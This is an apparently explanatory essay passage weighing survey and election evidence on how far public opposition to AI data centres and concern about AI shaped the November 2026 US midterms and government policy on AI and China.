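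The Republican pollster Brent Buchanan found that AI came last among the issues that drove people's votes in the November 2026 midterm elections, at 1% (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But in 41 local votes on data centres on the same day, the side opposed to building them won 40.

These local votes are weak evidence of what people think about racing with China, because someone who dislikes the noise of a data centre may be happy for the country to build it somewhere else. Talking Points Memo's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) reports an August survey of 1,000 adults in which 65% opposed data centres in their communities. When asked why, 28% mentioned environmental damage, 15% their quality of life and 10% the cost of electricity and water. Only 13% mentioned a broad distrust of AI or its industry.

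The survey's designers think the issue helped the Democrats, because people who opposed data centres were more likely to say they would vote for Democrats, even after accounting for party, ideology and demographics. But Democratic candidates had campaigned against data centres, so some people may have adopted the view because their candidate held it. The survey also asked people in August how they intended to vote, not how they actually voted. We can't tell from the survey or Buchanan's figure how many votes the issue changed.

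Politicians may respond to public opinion even if it moves few votes. A Democratic adviser quoted by Mills said that the Republican governor of Texas and the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania had both become more sceptical of data centres as the election approached. He took this as a sign of public pressure, but admitted that he had not seen their private polls. The public's preference on the pace of AI had less visible effect. In the September survey by the Associated Press and NORC, 67% disapproved of Trump's handling of AI, but he kept arguing against a slowdown. Seventeen days after the election he announced "joint guardrails" with Xi, but the two governments had agreed to talk about AI before voting began, so the election is at most part of the explanation.

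Officials might also misread voters, since people tend to overestimate how zero-sum others' beliefs are. A politician may assume that voters want to beat China whatever the consequences, and the polls on leadership would seem to confirm it. Voters who want a different policy have no obvious party to vote for. Labow reports that 23% trusted the Democrats more on AI and 21% the Republicans, while 39% thought that neither party could do a good job.
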